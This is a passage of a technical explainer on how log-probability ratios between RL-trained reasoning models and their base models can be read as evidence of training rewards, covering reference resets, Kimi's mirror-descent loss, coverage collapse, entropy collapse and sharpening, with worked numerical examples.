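The rule is harder to apply to individual tokens. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a token's optimal probability in one-stage training as its reference probability times exp(value/β), renormalised. That value depends on how the reference policy would continue the response. A reset changes the reference, so a token's log-ratio in the second stage depends on what the policy learned in the first stage as well as on the second stage's reward.

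### A two-stage example

Of the three responses from before, W is wrong, and A and B are correct. Stage 1 has β = 1 and gives each correct response a reward of 1. Stage 2 has β = 0.5 and uses the same reward, but subtracts 0.2 from A's because A is too long. In stage 2, A therefore earns 0.8 and B earns 1. Dividing these rewards by β gives 1.6 for A and 2.0 for B.

| Response | Base probability | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Stage 1 log-ratio minus W's | Stage 2 log-ratio minus W's | Total minus W's |
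|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.058 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.439 | 0.472 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.292 | 0.469 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

An auditor with only the base model and the final model sees 2.6 and 3.0, which many training histories could produce. A single stage at β = 1/3 with rewards of 0.87 for A and 1 for B would do so, as would the true stages in reverse order. So would a first stage at β = 1 that rewarded only B, followed by a second at β = 0.5 that gave 1.3 to A and 1 to B. In that case the second stage favoured A over B, the opposite of what happened. All these histories end in exactly the same policy, so no test of the final model could distinguish them.

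A checkpoint saved at the reset lets the auditor separate the stages. Comparing the checkpoint with the base model gives 1.0 for both A and B, and comparing the final model with the checkpoint gives 1.6 for A and 2.0 for B. Multiplying these values by each stage's β recovers the reward differences exactly. Even without knowing β, the auditor learns that A gained as much over W as B did in stage 1, but only 80% as much in stage 2. The totals across both stages give 87%, which is wrong for both.

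If the auditor's checkpoint is from midway through stage 2, part of the length penalty will appear to belong to stage 1.

### Where the sum breaks down

The log-ratios of successive stages always sum to the overall log-ratio, as those of DAPO's rounds do, but reading each one as a reward requires every stage to converge.

Suppose stage 1 stops early, as in the earlier example, and contributes 0.41 for each correct response instead of 1. If stage 2 converges, the totals are 2.0 and 2.4. The stage 2 terms are still 1.6 and 2.0, because the reference for stage 2 is the policy stage 1 actually produced. A checkpoint from the reset therefore confines the error to stage 1. Without that checkpoint, the auditor cannot tell a stage that stopped early from one with a smaller reward.

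ProRL's stages almost certainly all stopped before converging. At β = 0.0001, a converged stage would multiply the odds of a correct response by e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is even further out of reach than DeepSeek-R1's e¹⁰⁰⁰. NVIDIA reset the reference when training stalled or deteriorated, and DeepSeek did so after a fixed number of steps. Neither rule requires convergence. Early stopping also affects how individual tokens can be read. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that an intermediate policy's log-ratios need not satisfy the equations that link the values of successive tokens.

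When the task mixture changes between stages, a prompt may have a reward term in some stages but not others. ProRL's first two runs did not reward responses to instruction-following prompts, so their log-ratios on those prompts reflect only side effects of training on other tasks. DeepSeek-R1, unlike R1-Zero, went through supervised fine-tuning between its two stages of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning also changed the log-ratios, but the composition rule has no reward term for it.

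The reward can also change within a stage, as it does when ProRL v2's length penalty switches on or off between two resets. If the stage converged after the switch, its optimum would depend only on the final reward. If it did not converge, its log-ratio would reflect both rewards in unknown proportions. R1-Zero had a similar change when its maximum response length doubled to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200, between the reference replacements due at steps 8,000 and 8,400. Some responses that the old limit would have cut off could then earn a reward.

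Not knowing β matters little if it is the same in every stage, but if it varies, the log-ratios can rank responses differently from their total rewards. Suppose response C gets a reward of 1 in a stage with β = 1 and 0 in a stage with β = 0.5, while response D gets 0 in the first stage and 0.8 in the second. C has the higher total reward, but D has the higher log-ratio (1.6 versus 1.0, relative to a response that got no reward in either stage).

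### What ProRL's published account and weights settle

For the first version, *Scaling Up RL* gives the starting model, the tasks, the order of the changes, and β = 0.0001 as the default throughout. It reports one reset before run 2 and two in runs 6 and 7, but doesn't specify whether each of the other runs began with one, so the number of terms in the sum is uncertain.

NVIDIA documents ProRL v2 less fully. It gives a formula for the penalty but no value for β, and a range of intervals between resets but not the steps at which they happened. The formula also clips each token's log-ratio to between −10 and 10, so the derivation of the tilted posterior does not strictly apply to tokens whose log-ratios fall outside that range. NVIDIA's announcement describes the new reference both as the "current policy" and as the "current best checkpoint", which can be different models when validation scores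 have stalled. An auditor would need the references used in training to separate the stages.

NVIDIA released the first ProRL model, ProRL v2 and the BroRL model. These are the products of long training and don't provide the policy from each reset. Comparing the first ProRL model with its starting model therefore measures the combined change over all eight runs. The first model could be an intermediate checkpoint for ProRL v2 if v2 continued from it, but NVIDIA's announcement compares the two without stating that v2 did. If the two models were trained separately, the log-ratio between them is not a term in either one's sum.

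BroRL's last 419 training steps are easier to separate from earlier training because Liu and colleagues started from the public ProRL v2 checkpoint. The log-ratio between that checkpoint and the final BroRL model covers only those steps, which used 512 responses per prompt and a context window of 16,384 tokens, twice ProRL v2's. Converting the log-ratio into a reward still requires β and evidence of convergence. BroRL also inherits ProRL v2's periodic reference resets, so even these 419 steps may span more than one stage.

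### Inferring a reward before training converges

An auditor with enough checkpoints might not need to assume that training converged, if they know how each update works. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) studied an observer who watches another agent improve. They assumed that each new policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(value/α), where the value is the action's value under the previous policy and α is the weight on randomness. They proved that the observer can then use two consecutive policies to recover a reward with the same optimal policy as the true reward, provided the observer also knows α, the discount on future rewards and how actions change the environment.

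The first test used a small grid world. The learner's initial policy moved at random and scored −19.7, and after one improvement it scored 0.72. An agent trained on the reward inferred from those two policies scored 5.68, the best possible. In a harder test, the observer had only 1,000 sampled moves from each policy and assumed α = 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. The observer's agent still outscored the learner for three of the four learning methods. With Q-learning, which doesn't follow the update the observer assumed, the agent scored 3.65 and the learner 3.99, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

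Language models learn by gradient updates, which are closer to the setting of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020). In that setting, an observer has a sequence of the learner's parameters, with sample behaviour from each policy, and looks for a reward that explains every update. The plain gradient step in the discussion of DAPO shows why this could work. Responses A and B had earned the same reward, but the step raised their logits by 0.15α and 0.10α, where α is the learning rate. Dividing each change by the response's probability before the step gives +0.5α for both, which reveals the equal reward. This division does not work in a real reasoning model because of shared parameters and the Adam optimiser. An auditor would need a model of those effects, and checkpoints much closer together than one per reset.

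## Kimi's updates and the mirror-descent reading

ProRL keeps each reference for hundreds of steps. Policy mirror descent replaces the reference every round, so each round solves a small problem that penalises distance from the latest policy. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi reasoning models with a version of this method. The Kimi objective never penalises distance from the base model, but in the ideal case the log-ratio to the base model still ranks responses by reward. The mirror-descent reading extends that claim to recipes like DAPO, assuming their updates roughly approximate mirror descent.

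### One round, and many

Call the policy at the start of a round πₜ. The next policy maximises

expected reward − (1/η) · KL(π‖πₜ)

where η, the step size, is the inverse of the penalty coefficient β. The solution is the tilted posterior with πₜ as the reference:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(η · r(y)) / Zₜ

By the composition rule for resets, t rounds with the same reward multiply the base model's probabilities by exp(tη · r(y)). Here is the three-response example with η = 1, where W is wrong and A and B are correct:

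| Rounds | W | A | B | Log-ratio of A or B minus W's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.439 | 0.292 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.528 | 0.352 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.596 | 0.397 | 5 |

The probabilities of A and B stay in a 3:2 ratio throughout, and the policy approaches the base model conditioned on correctness. DAPO's objective scores that policy and one that has collapsed on A equally. Mirror descent reaches the first because its updates preserve that ratio, whereas a plain gradient step raises A's probability relative to B's.

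An auditor who sees a gap of 5 can conclude that A and B earned the same reward and that W earned less. The auditor can't determine the size of the reward, because five rounds at η = 1 and fifty at η = 0.1 produce the same policy. With more than two reward levels, the auditor also learns the relative sizes of the reward differences within a prompt.

### Fitting log-ratios by squared loss

The exact update requires Zₜ, a sum over every possible response. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, get around this with a regression. At the optimum, β times a response's log-ratio to πₜ equals its reward minus a constant for the prompt. So they sample responses from πₜ and train the new policy to make the two sides agree, with the mean reward r̄ of the samples standing in for the constant:

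loss = average over responses from πₜ of [r(y) − r̄ − β · log(π(y)/πₜ(y))]²

The loss penalizes leaving πₜ implicitly, without a separate KL term, because it treats a log-ratio larger than the reward justifies as an error.

The mean reward is not quite the right constant. With β = 1, the regression targets in the example are +0.5 for A and B and −0.5 for W. Probabilities that hit all three would sum to 1.13. The regression therefore has to compromise, and Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out the compromise exactly. In a form equivalent to theirs, each response's log-ratio s satisfies

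s + c · exp(s) = (r − r̄)/β

where c is a non-negative number, fixed for each prompt, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The left side increases with s, so a higher reward always means a higher log-ratio, and equal rewards mean equal log-ratios. A and B still stay at 3:2. The exponential term holds back large increases, and the gap between A and W comes out at 0.91 instead of 1.

That error is small, but it grows as β shrinks, and Xu and colleagues trained with values between 0.005 and 0.1. Suppose β is 0.1 and the rewards are 0 for W, 0.5 for A and 1 for B. An exact mirror-descent step would put A 5 above W and B 10 above W, but Kimi's loss puts them 3.5 and 4.8 above. An auditor would get the order right but would conclude that A's reward was about three-quarters of B's, when it was half. Correcting this requires knowing c and β, and neither can be read from the model.

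When β is small and the reward is 0 or 1, Xu and colleagues show that a wrong response's log-ratio in one round is about −p/β, where p is the success rate on that prompt. Wrong answers therefore lose much less probability on hard prompts than on easy ones. Log-ratios recorded while they trained Qwen2.5-7B fit this pattern. The lowest values fell further as accuracy improved, but not as far as in a variant that estimated the true constant from the samples. That variant was unstable, while Kimi's version trained smoothly and averaged 19.6% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at the best settings, against 13.8% for GRPO. The distortion therefore seems to help training, although it is a problem for auditors.

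The choice of constant matters more here than in ordinary policy-gradient training, where subtracting any fixed amount from a prompt's rewards doesn't change the expected update. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues show in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) that in squared-loss training the subtraction changes the loss's target policy. Subtracting the right constant gives the mirror-descent update, while subtracting less makes the update more cautious and subtracting more makes it more aggressive. The true mean reward is never above the right constant, so Kimi's loss is on the cautious side, apart from sampling error.

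Squared loss can also be used with a fixed reference. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Gao, 2025) describes a related algorithm, A\*-PO, in which the current policy generates the responses but the log-ratio is always taken against the original reference. If training drives the loss to zero, a single comparison between the final model and the reference gives the reward up to a constant for each prompt, without summing over rounds. In practice, A\*-PO uses a larger β to estimate the constant than to fit the log-ratios, which brings back the cautious distortion.

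### Later Kimi models

Xu and colleagues report that Kimi K2 kept the loss from k1.5. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) changes it in two ways that matter for log-ratios. The squared penalty now applies to each token instead of to the whole response, and tokens whose log-ratio to the sampling policy falls outside a fixed range get no policy gradient, whatever the sign of their advantage. If training could set each token's log-ratio freely, a given advantage would shift them all by about the same amount. The log-ratio of a whole response would then grow with its length, and a long correct answer would appear to have received more reward than a short one with the same reward.

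The reward also alternates between two phases. In the first, which lasts a set number of iterations, a correct response that exceeds the problem's token budget earns nothing if the model's average accuracy on that problem has reached a threshold. In the second, length does not affect the reward. Under ideal mirror descent with equal time in each phase, over-budget correct answers would gain half as much relative to wrong answers as correct answers within the budget. On problems below the accuracy threshold, both kinds of correct answer would gain equally. Kimi k1.5 has a simpler version of this complication, because its developers introduced a length penalty partway through training.

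### Standardised advantages and the scale of each prompt

GRPO and DAPO standardise their advantages by dividing by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. If a mirror-descent step used the standardised advantage as its reward, the log-odds of a correct response would rise by η/√(p(1 − p)) per round. With η = 1, the increase is 2 on a prompt the model solves half the time and 3.3 on one it solves 90% of the time.

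| Success rate | Exact step on raw reward, β = 0.1 | Kimi's loss on raw reward, β = 0.1 | Exact step on standardised advantage, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.1 | 3.3 |

Only the first method puts every prompt on the same scale. Kimi's loss produces bigger gaps for easy prompts in this range, and standardising produces bigger gaps for very easy and very hard prompts.

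The differences compound because p changes from round to round. A prompt that starts at 50% reaches 88% after one standardised step with η = 1, and the next step adds 3.1 to the gap, for a total of 5.1. A prompt that starts at 90% gains 3.3 and then 16, for a total of 19. Real groups are too small to produce a gap of 16 in one round. In a group of 16 responses, at least one must be wrong for the group to matter, so the gap cannot exceed 4.1 per round. Still, two prompts with the same verifier and the same number of rounds can end up with very different log-ratios. The ranking within each prompt is preserved, but a larger log-ratio on one prompt than on another does not mean a larger reward.

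### How exact each round has to be

No real training run solves its rounds exactly. Huang and colleagues studied how much error the method can tolerate, in a framework they call Approximate Policy Mirror Descent. Their results depend on the base model's response coverage, C, the average number of samples needed to see a best response to a prompt. A lower C is better. In the three-response example, a best response has probability 0.5, so C is 2.

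If every round is exact, the expected reward after t rounds falls short of the maximum by at most log(C)/(ηt). In the example with η = 1, the bound after two rounds is 0.35 and the true shortfall is 0.12. The bound grows only logarithmically in C, so it implies that a base model that needs a thousand samples to find a best response requires only about ten times as many rounds as one that needs two.

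With approximate rounds, almost the same bound holds, with 2C in place of C, as long as the KL divergence from each new policy to the exact update is no more than

1 / (64 · C · T² · log(eT))

where T is the planned number of rounds. On most prompts, every policy along the way then also produces a best response at least half as often as the base model did. "Most" means at least 79% of prompts for a hundred rounds. The tolerance is tight. For C = 2 it is about 0.000024 for ten rounds and 0.00000014 for a hundred.

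Huang and colleagues point out that common practice is quite different, with one to four gradient steps per round and often no penalty. Their full guarantees, including one for a Kimi-style algorithm, cover only a simplified model that adjusts weights on frozen features and treats a response as a single choice. For the Kimi-style loss, the guarantee also requires small steps to control the bias from using the mean reward, and η must shrink as the target accuracy tightens. Small steps also make Kimi's log-ratios track the reward closely, so the theory offers the most reassurance in cases where the auditor's problem is already mild.

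### Coverage collapse

The same paper has a much less favorable result for training that does not reset its reference. Huang and colleagues analyze REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method, in a setting that should be easy, with a single prompt, a separate logit for every response and exact gradients. They prove that for some rewards and base models, the best response starts with a probability of at least one in six and then becomes exponentially rare while expected reward rises. To end within ε of the maximum reward, the policy must first pass through a point where the best response has a probability of roughly exp(−1/√ε), up to a constant in the exponent. The gradient for that response nearly vanishes there, and recovery takes exponentially many steps.

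A penalty for leaving the base model does not prevent this at any strength. A penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal final policy is also too weak to have much effect until this has already happened.

A gradient step can make the best response less likely. Suppose the base model gives probability 0.2 to a best response with reward 1 and 0.5 to a good response with reward 0.9. The remaining 0.3 is spread evenly over a hundred wrong responses with reward 0. After one small gradient step at learning rate α, the log-ratios are +0.049α for the good response, −0.006α for the best one and −0.078α for each wrong one. Expected reward still rises. The good response gets the larger push because the policy samples it more often, and its gain takes probability from all the others, including the best response. A mirror-descent step with η = 1 gives log-ratios of +0.27 for the best response, +0.17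 for the good one and −0.73 for each wrong one, the same order as their rewards.

The best response's probability drops only slightly in this example, but it drops exponentially in the theorem. If a best response fell from one in six to one in a million, its log-ratio at that checkpoint would be −12. By the end of training, the log-ratio would be positive and could reach +1.8. Someone who had only the intermediate checkpoint would mistake the most rewarded response for one of the most heavily punished.

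How far this carries over to reasoning models depends on the reward. With a 0-or-1 verifier, the expected reward on a prompt is the total probability of correct responses, so one cannot rise while the other falls. Coverage collapse on a single prompt therefore requires at least three reward levels. DAPO's overlong penalty creates these levels, as does ProRL's partial credit for programs that pass some of their tests. When prompts share parameters, training could presumably also raise the reward on one while lowering it on another. Even with a 0-or-1 reward, a particular correct response such as B can become very rare while another comes to dominate.

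Training with the penalty that mirror descent calls for may not produce mirror-descent log-ratios if the optimiser does not reach the optimum. *LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) tests a choice among 50 options whose advantages have three separate peaks. It trains one policy with GRPO plus a KL penalty towards the sampling policy, and another with a loss that fits the tilted distribution directly. The two losses have the same theoretical optimum, and both policies were trained for 4,000 steps. The directly fitted policy recovered all three peaks, but the GRPO policy put its probability on a single option. This is a toy problem with 32 samples per step, but it shows that a mirror-descent objective does not guarantee mirror-descent log-ratios.

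### Small average error and rare responses

Even a run that met Huang and colleagues' tolerance would have unreliable log-ratios for some responses. KL divergence averages errors over the responses the new policy generates, so errors on responses that the policy no longer generates barely affect it.

Suppose the exact update gives some response a probability of 10⁻⁵, but the trained policy gives it 10⁻¹² and scales all other responses up slightly. The log-ratio for that response is wrong by −16, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00001, within the ten-round tolerance of 0.000024. Later rounds multiply whatever probability is left, so they carry the error forward.

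For language models this is the normal case, because every long response is rare. A response of 1,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.1 per token has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³. A bound on KL divergence therefore limits the error in totals, such as the probability of getting the answer right, and ensures that most responses sampled from the new policy have close to the right log-ratio for that round. It doesn't ensure this for a response that an auditor writes by hand, or one that only the base model would produce. Those are often the responses of interest, since they include whatever training suppressed.

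Squared-loss training does somewhat better because it averages over responses from the policy at the start of the round, which include some of the responses that round suppressed. But it still has the same weakness, since an error of 10 in the log-ratio of responses with a combined probability of one in a million adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error of the log-ratio.

### Accumulated values

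The analysis so far treats each response as a single choice with one reward. When the choices are individual tokens, each round multiplies a token's probability by exp(η × value), and that value changes as the policy gets better at continuing the response. The log-ratio adds up the values from every round, which amounts to the implicit averaging that Vieillard and colleagues found.

Suppose a solution can open with either of two tokens. After the first, the model succeeds 20% of the time in round 1, 50% in round 2 and 90% in round 3, because training improves the rest of the solution. After the second, it succeeds 50% of the time in every round. Over two rounds the accumulated values are 0.7 and 1.0, so the log-ratios favour the second token, even though the first is much the better choice going into round 3. A third round brings the totals to 1.6 and 1.5, which reverses the ranking even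 though the reward has not changed.

Vieillard and colleagues assume that the policy update is exact and that all the error is in the value estimates. Under that assumption, the errors partly cancel over the rounds. This result does not carry over to DAPO, which has no learned value function and updates its policy with a short run of clipped gradient steps that do not solve a penalised problem. The warning about history still applies, because a token's log-ratio in a DAPO model also builds up from advantages measured against a succession of different policies.

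### Successive policies

Jacq and colleagues' method of inferring a reward from two consecutive policies avoids this problem by using a single improvement. It assumes an update in which the previous policy affects the new one only through the values, whereas mirror descent also multiplies by the previous policy's probabilities. Applied unchanged to a mirror-descent learner, the method would therefore attribute tendencies inherited from the base model to the reward. Replacing the new policy's log-probability with the log-ratio between the two policies corrects this and gives η times the advantage under the older policy, up to a constant.

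Some of the method's other requirements are easy to meet in this setting. When a model writes a solution without tools, choosing a token just adds it to the text, so the observer knows how actions change the environment. Rewards come at the end, usually without a discount. The unknown step size affects only the scale.

DAPO's updates do not follow the mirror-descent update rule, because DAPO uses probability-weighted steps, per-prompt standardisation, shared parameters and the Adam optimiser. The mirror-descent reading also needs consecutive policies, which are missing from a release that contains only the base and final models.

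An auditor with only those two models can still test one prediction by plotting the final log-probabilities of many correct responses to the same prompt against their base log-probabilities. The responses should be of similar length so that an overlong penalty does not give them different rewards. Exact mirror descent gives a line with a slope of 1, because equal rewards preserve relative probabilities. Plain gradient ascent gives a slope above 1, because it favors responses that were already likely. Shen and colleagues found a slope of 1.13 for chess moves, but they pooled correct and wrong moves, so their result does not show which description fits. If a DAPO model's slope on correct responses were clearly above 1, differences between their log-ratios would partly reflect their probabilities under the base model, and an auditor who ranked the responses by log-ratio would infer preferences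 that were not in the verifier's rewards.

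## Models whose entropy has collapsed

Reinforcement learning with a verifier usually makes a model's outputs much less random. When little randomness is left, the base model's probabilities largely determine the log-ratio of anything the trained model writes, whatever the reward was. Base probabilities also determine the log-ratio if training has only sharpened the base model, but then the relationship has the opposite sign.

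### How entropy falls

Entropy is the usual measure of randomness. At one position in a response, it is −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, and researchers average it over many positions. An entropy of zero means the next token is certain, and an entropy of 0.25 is about that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93% and 7%.

The open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts with an entropy of about 0.25. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained it with GRPO on DAPO's data in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. Its entropy dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon reached almost zero, whether they made eight updates per batch of responses or only one.

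In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and coding problems with no reference penalty, sampling 8 responses to each of 512 prompts per round. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

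They also found that a simple curve fits the two quantities together:

accuracy = b − a · exp(entropy)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data but hardly at all on the algorithm. At zero entropy the accuracy is b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. The exponential curve is almost a straight line at these entropies. For a model that starts at an entropy of 0.25, the first half of the fall to zero brings 53% of the total gain in accuracy.

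Later work has weakened the idea that models must lose entropy to gain accuracy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a bonus for randomness whenever its entropy fell below the starting value. Entropy recovered and stayed near that value, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of an ordinary run. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, but +0.42 on AIME 2024. If gaining accuracy generally required losing entropy, both correlations would be strongly negative. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, and the 7-billion-parameter model still finished at 71.0% on the Math-500 benchmark, compared with 77.2% for DAPO. However, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical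 Report* (2025) finds that faster collapse generally goes with worse test results. Cui and colleagues say that their relation may not be universal, and it describes runs without any intervention to control entropy. An auditor therefore can't use a model's entropy to work out how much it learned.

### Why likely, rewarded responses lower entropy

Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a first-order formula. For a policy with a separate logit for each response,

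change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log p(y), change in the logit of y)

where the covariance weights each response by its current probability. Entropy falls when training raises the logits of responses that are already likely.

In the three-response example, the first step of plain gradient ascent raises entropy by about 0.06α, where α is the learning rate. The most likely response, W, is wrong, so training lowers its probability and makes the distribution more even. If training later reaches probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.2 each for B and W, the most likely response, A, is correct, and the next step lowers entropy by about 0.05α.

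Real training mostly resembles the later step. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues measured a positive covariance throughout, and it was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones. The likely responses were usually correct, particularly on easy prompts. Covariance also varied greatly across tokens. In the first training step, it averaged 5.65 for the top 0.02% of tokens, compared with 0.003 over all tokens.

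This suggests that entropy can be controlled by restraining only the extreme tokens. Cui and colleagues' KL-Cov method penalises at most 0.2% of tokens for moving away from the policy that generated the latest responses. When the baseline's entropy levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. Average accuracy rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The penalty does not measure distance from the base model, so it does not make the reward recoverable from the log-ratio.

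DAPO's higher upper clipping limit, or clip-higher, works on the same principle, because it mainly lets rare tokens become more likely, which spreads probability out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that tokens clipped at the upper limit would mostly have increased entropy, while those clipped at the lower limit would mostly have reduced it, so raising the upper limit lets through more of the updates that increase entropy. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it.

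The change can reverse the trend. In Jin and colleagues' runs, entropy rose during training with the 1.28 limit. The entropy of a model trained with DAPO may therefore not have collapsed, and an auditor should measure it by sampling from the model.

### The log-ratio of a collapsed model's own outputs

Write p for the trained policy and q for the base model. If p is nearly deterministic, its own outputs have probabilities close to 1, so log p(y) is close to zero and

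log-ratio ≈ −log q(y)

The right-hand side is the base-model surprisal, which measures how unlikely the base model was to write that response. This is why A had a log-ratio of 1.20, or −log 0.3, under the earlier policy that had collapsed on it. If the policy had collapsed on the wrong answer, W, instead, W's log-ratio would have been 0.69.

Real models are not deterministic over whole responses, even when their entropy per token is tiny. Suppose a trained model writes 2,000 tokens with an entropy of 0.01 nats per token. Its total entropy is 20 nats, equivalent to an even choice among 485 million responses. If the base model's average surprisal on those tokens is 0.2 nats, the response's log-probability is about −20 under the trained model and −400 under the base model. The log-ratio is then about 380, within 5% of the base model's surprisal. The surprisal is still a good approximation of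 the log-ratio because it is so much larger than the entropy. The approximation would fail for a model whose outputs were also almost certain under the base model.

Doubling the length of a response would double its log-ratio without changing the reward. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect but leaves the dependence on surprisal. As a result, if the policy has collapsed onto a rare wrong answer, that answer can have a much higher log-ratio than a common correct one.

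Comparing a collapsed model's outputs across prompts could even reverse the expected relationship between log-ratios and correctness. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model generally gave its correct responses a higher average probability per token than its wrong ones. After GRPO, both probabilities had risen and the gap between them had narrowed, as one would expect when nearly all of a model's outputs have log-probabilities close to zero. If the base model also gives a higher probability to the trained model's correct outputs, those outputs will have lower log-ratios than the wrong ones. Methods that use log-ratios to predict an agent's success have to account for this possible reversal.

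### The log-ratio under pure sharpening

Pure sharpening, as described earlier, raises the base distribution to a power greater than 1, here called k, and renormalises it:

p(y) = q(y)ᵏ / Z, where Z = sum over y of q(y)ᵏ

Taking logarithms and subtracting log q(y) gives

log-ratio = (k − 1) · log q(y) − log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so this is the straight line that the sharpening reading predicts.

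With k = 4, the probability of W rises from 0.5 to 0.87, because 0.5⁴ is much larger than 0.3⁴ or 0.2⁴. The probability of A falls to 0.11 and that of B to 0.02, so the chance of a correct answer drops from 50% to 13%. W, the wrong but common answer, has the highest log-ratio, so an auditor who treated the log-ratio as a reward would conclude that training had favoured W.

The two relationships have opposite signs because they involve different comparisons. For a collapsed policy's own outputs on different prompts, the log-ratio falls as base log-probability rises, with a slope of −1. For different responses to one prompt under pure sharpening, it rises with a slope of k − 1. Adding a second, easier prompt shows both patterns in the same sharpened policy, again with k = 4:

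| Prompt | Base probability | Probability after sharpening | Log-ratio | Base-model surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.866 | +0.55 | 0.69 |
| First | 0.3 | 0.112 | −0.98 | 1.20 |
| First | 0.2 | 0.022 | −2.20 | 1.61 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.999 | +0.22 | 0.22 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.001 | −4.80 | 1.90 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.00002 | −8.10 | 3.00 |

Within each prompt, the more likely response has the higher log-ratio. Across prompts, the order can be reversed. If the sharpened policy nearly always gives two responses whose base probabilities were 0.5 and 0.8, the second has the lower log-ratio because its probability had less room to rise. The two formulas agree in the limit. As k grows, all the probability goes to the most likely response y, so Z approaches q(y)ᵏ and the log-ratio of y approaches −log q(y).

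A regression that pools responses from many prompts would mix the two slopes and could give a combined slope of either sign. Subtracting each prompt's averages first avoids this.

The straight line also depends on sharpening whole responses. Sampling at a low temperature sharpens each next-token distribution separately, and *Reasoning with Sampling* shows that this gives a different distribution. Suppose one opening token leads to a single response with probability 0.4, and another leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives the first opening a weight of 0.16 and the second 0.12 (three times 0.04), so the first becomes more likely. Squaring the probabilities of the opening tokens gives 0.16 and 0.36, so the second remains more likely. Low temperature therefore makes the base model's most likely response less probable, with a log-ratio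 of −0.26, while each of the others has a log-ratio of +0.14.

### The case for sharpening

Researchers use "sharpening" for two claims about RLVR. One is that training concentrates probability on responses the base model could already produce. The other is that training favours whatever the base model already preferred, right or wrong. Only the second claim implies the straight line. A base model conditioned on correctness satisfies the first claim but not the second.

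Much of the best-known evidence supports the first claim. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. A DAPO model also lost its early lead. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. One base model correctly answered 25 very hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

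Loss of coverage shows that training does more than filter out wrong answers, because conditioning on correctness would never lower pass@k on any problem. But it doesn't show which responses training concentrated on. Pure sharpening would make a policy collapse on the most common answer, leaving it unable to solve problems where that answer is wrong. A policy that favours the most likely correct response on its training problems could also lose unusual solutions that other problems need. Yue and colleagues found that lower entropy explained only part of the loss. When they raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. In NVIDIA's ProRL results, by contrast, the trained model solved some problems that its base model rarely or never solved.

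Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, the exponential of a response's average surprisal per token. They sampled 16 responses to each of two AIME problems from the base and trained models. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses matched the lower end of its perplexity on its own, so the trained model's responses were quite likely under the base model. Two problems are a small sample, and a few decisive tokens may barely change an average. Ten tokens with a surprisal of 5 add only 0.01 to the average over a 5,000-token response, which raises perplexity by about 1%.

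*Reasoning with Sampling*, by Karan and Du, gives evidence for the second claim by sharpening a base model without training it. The method samples approximately from the base distribution raised to the fourth power. It builds a response in blocks, repeatedly picking a random position, rewriting everything after it, and accepting or rejecting the new version according to how likely it is under the base model. It uses no verifier and generates roughly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On Math-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, power sampling beat GRPO by 57.3% to 53.7%, although the GRPO model had been trained only on mathematics.

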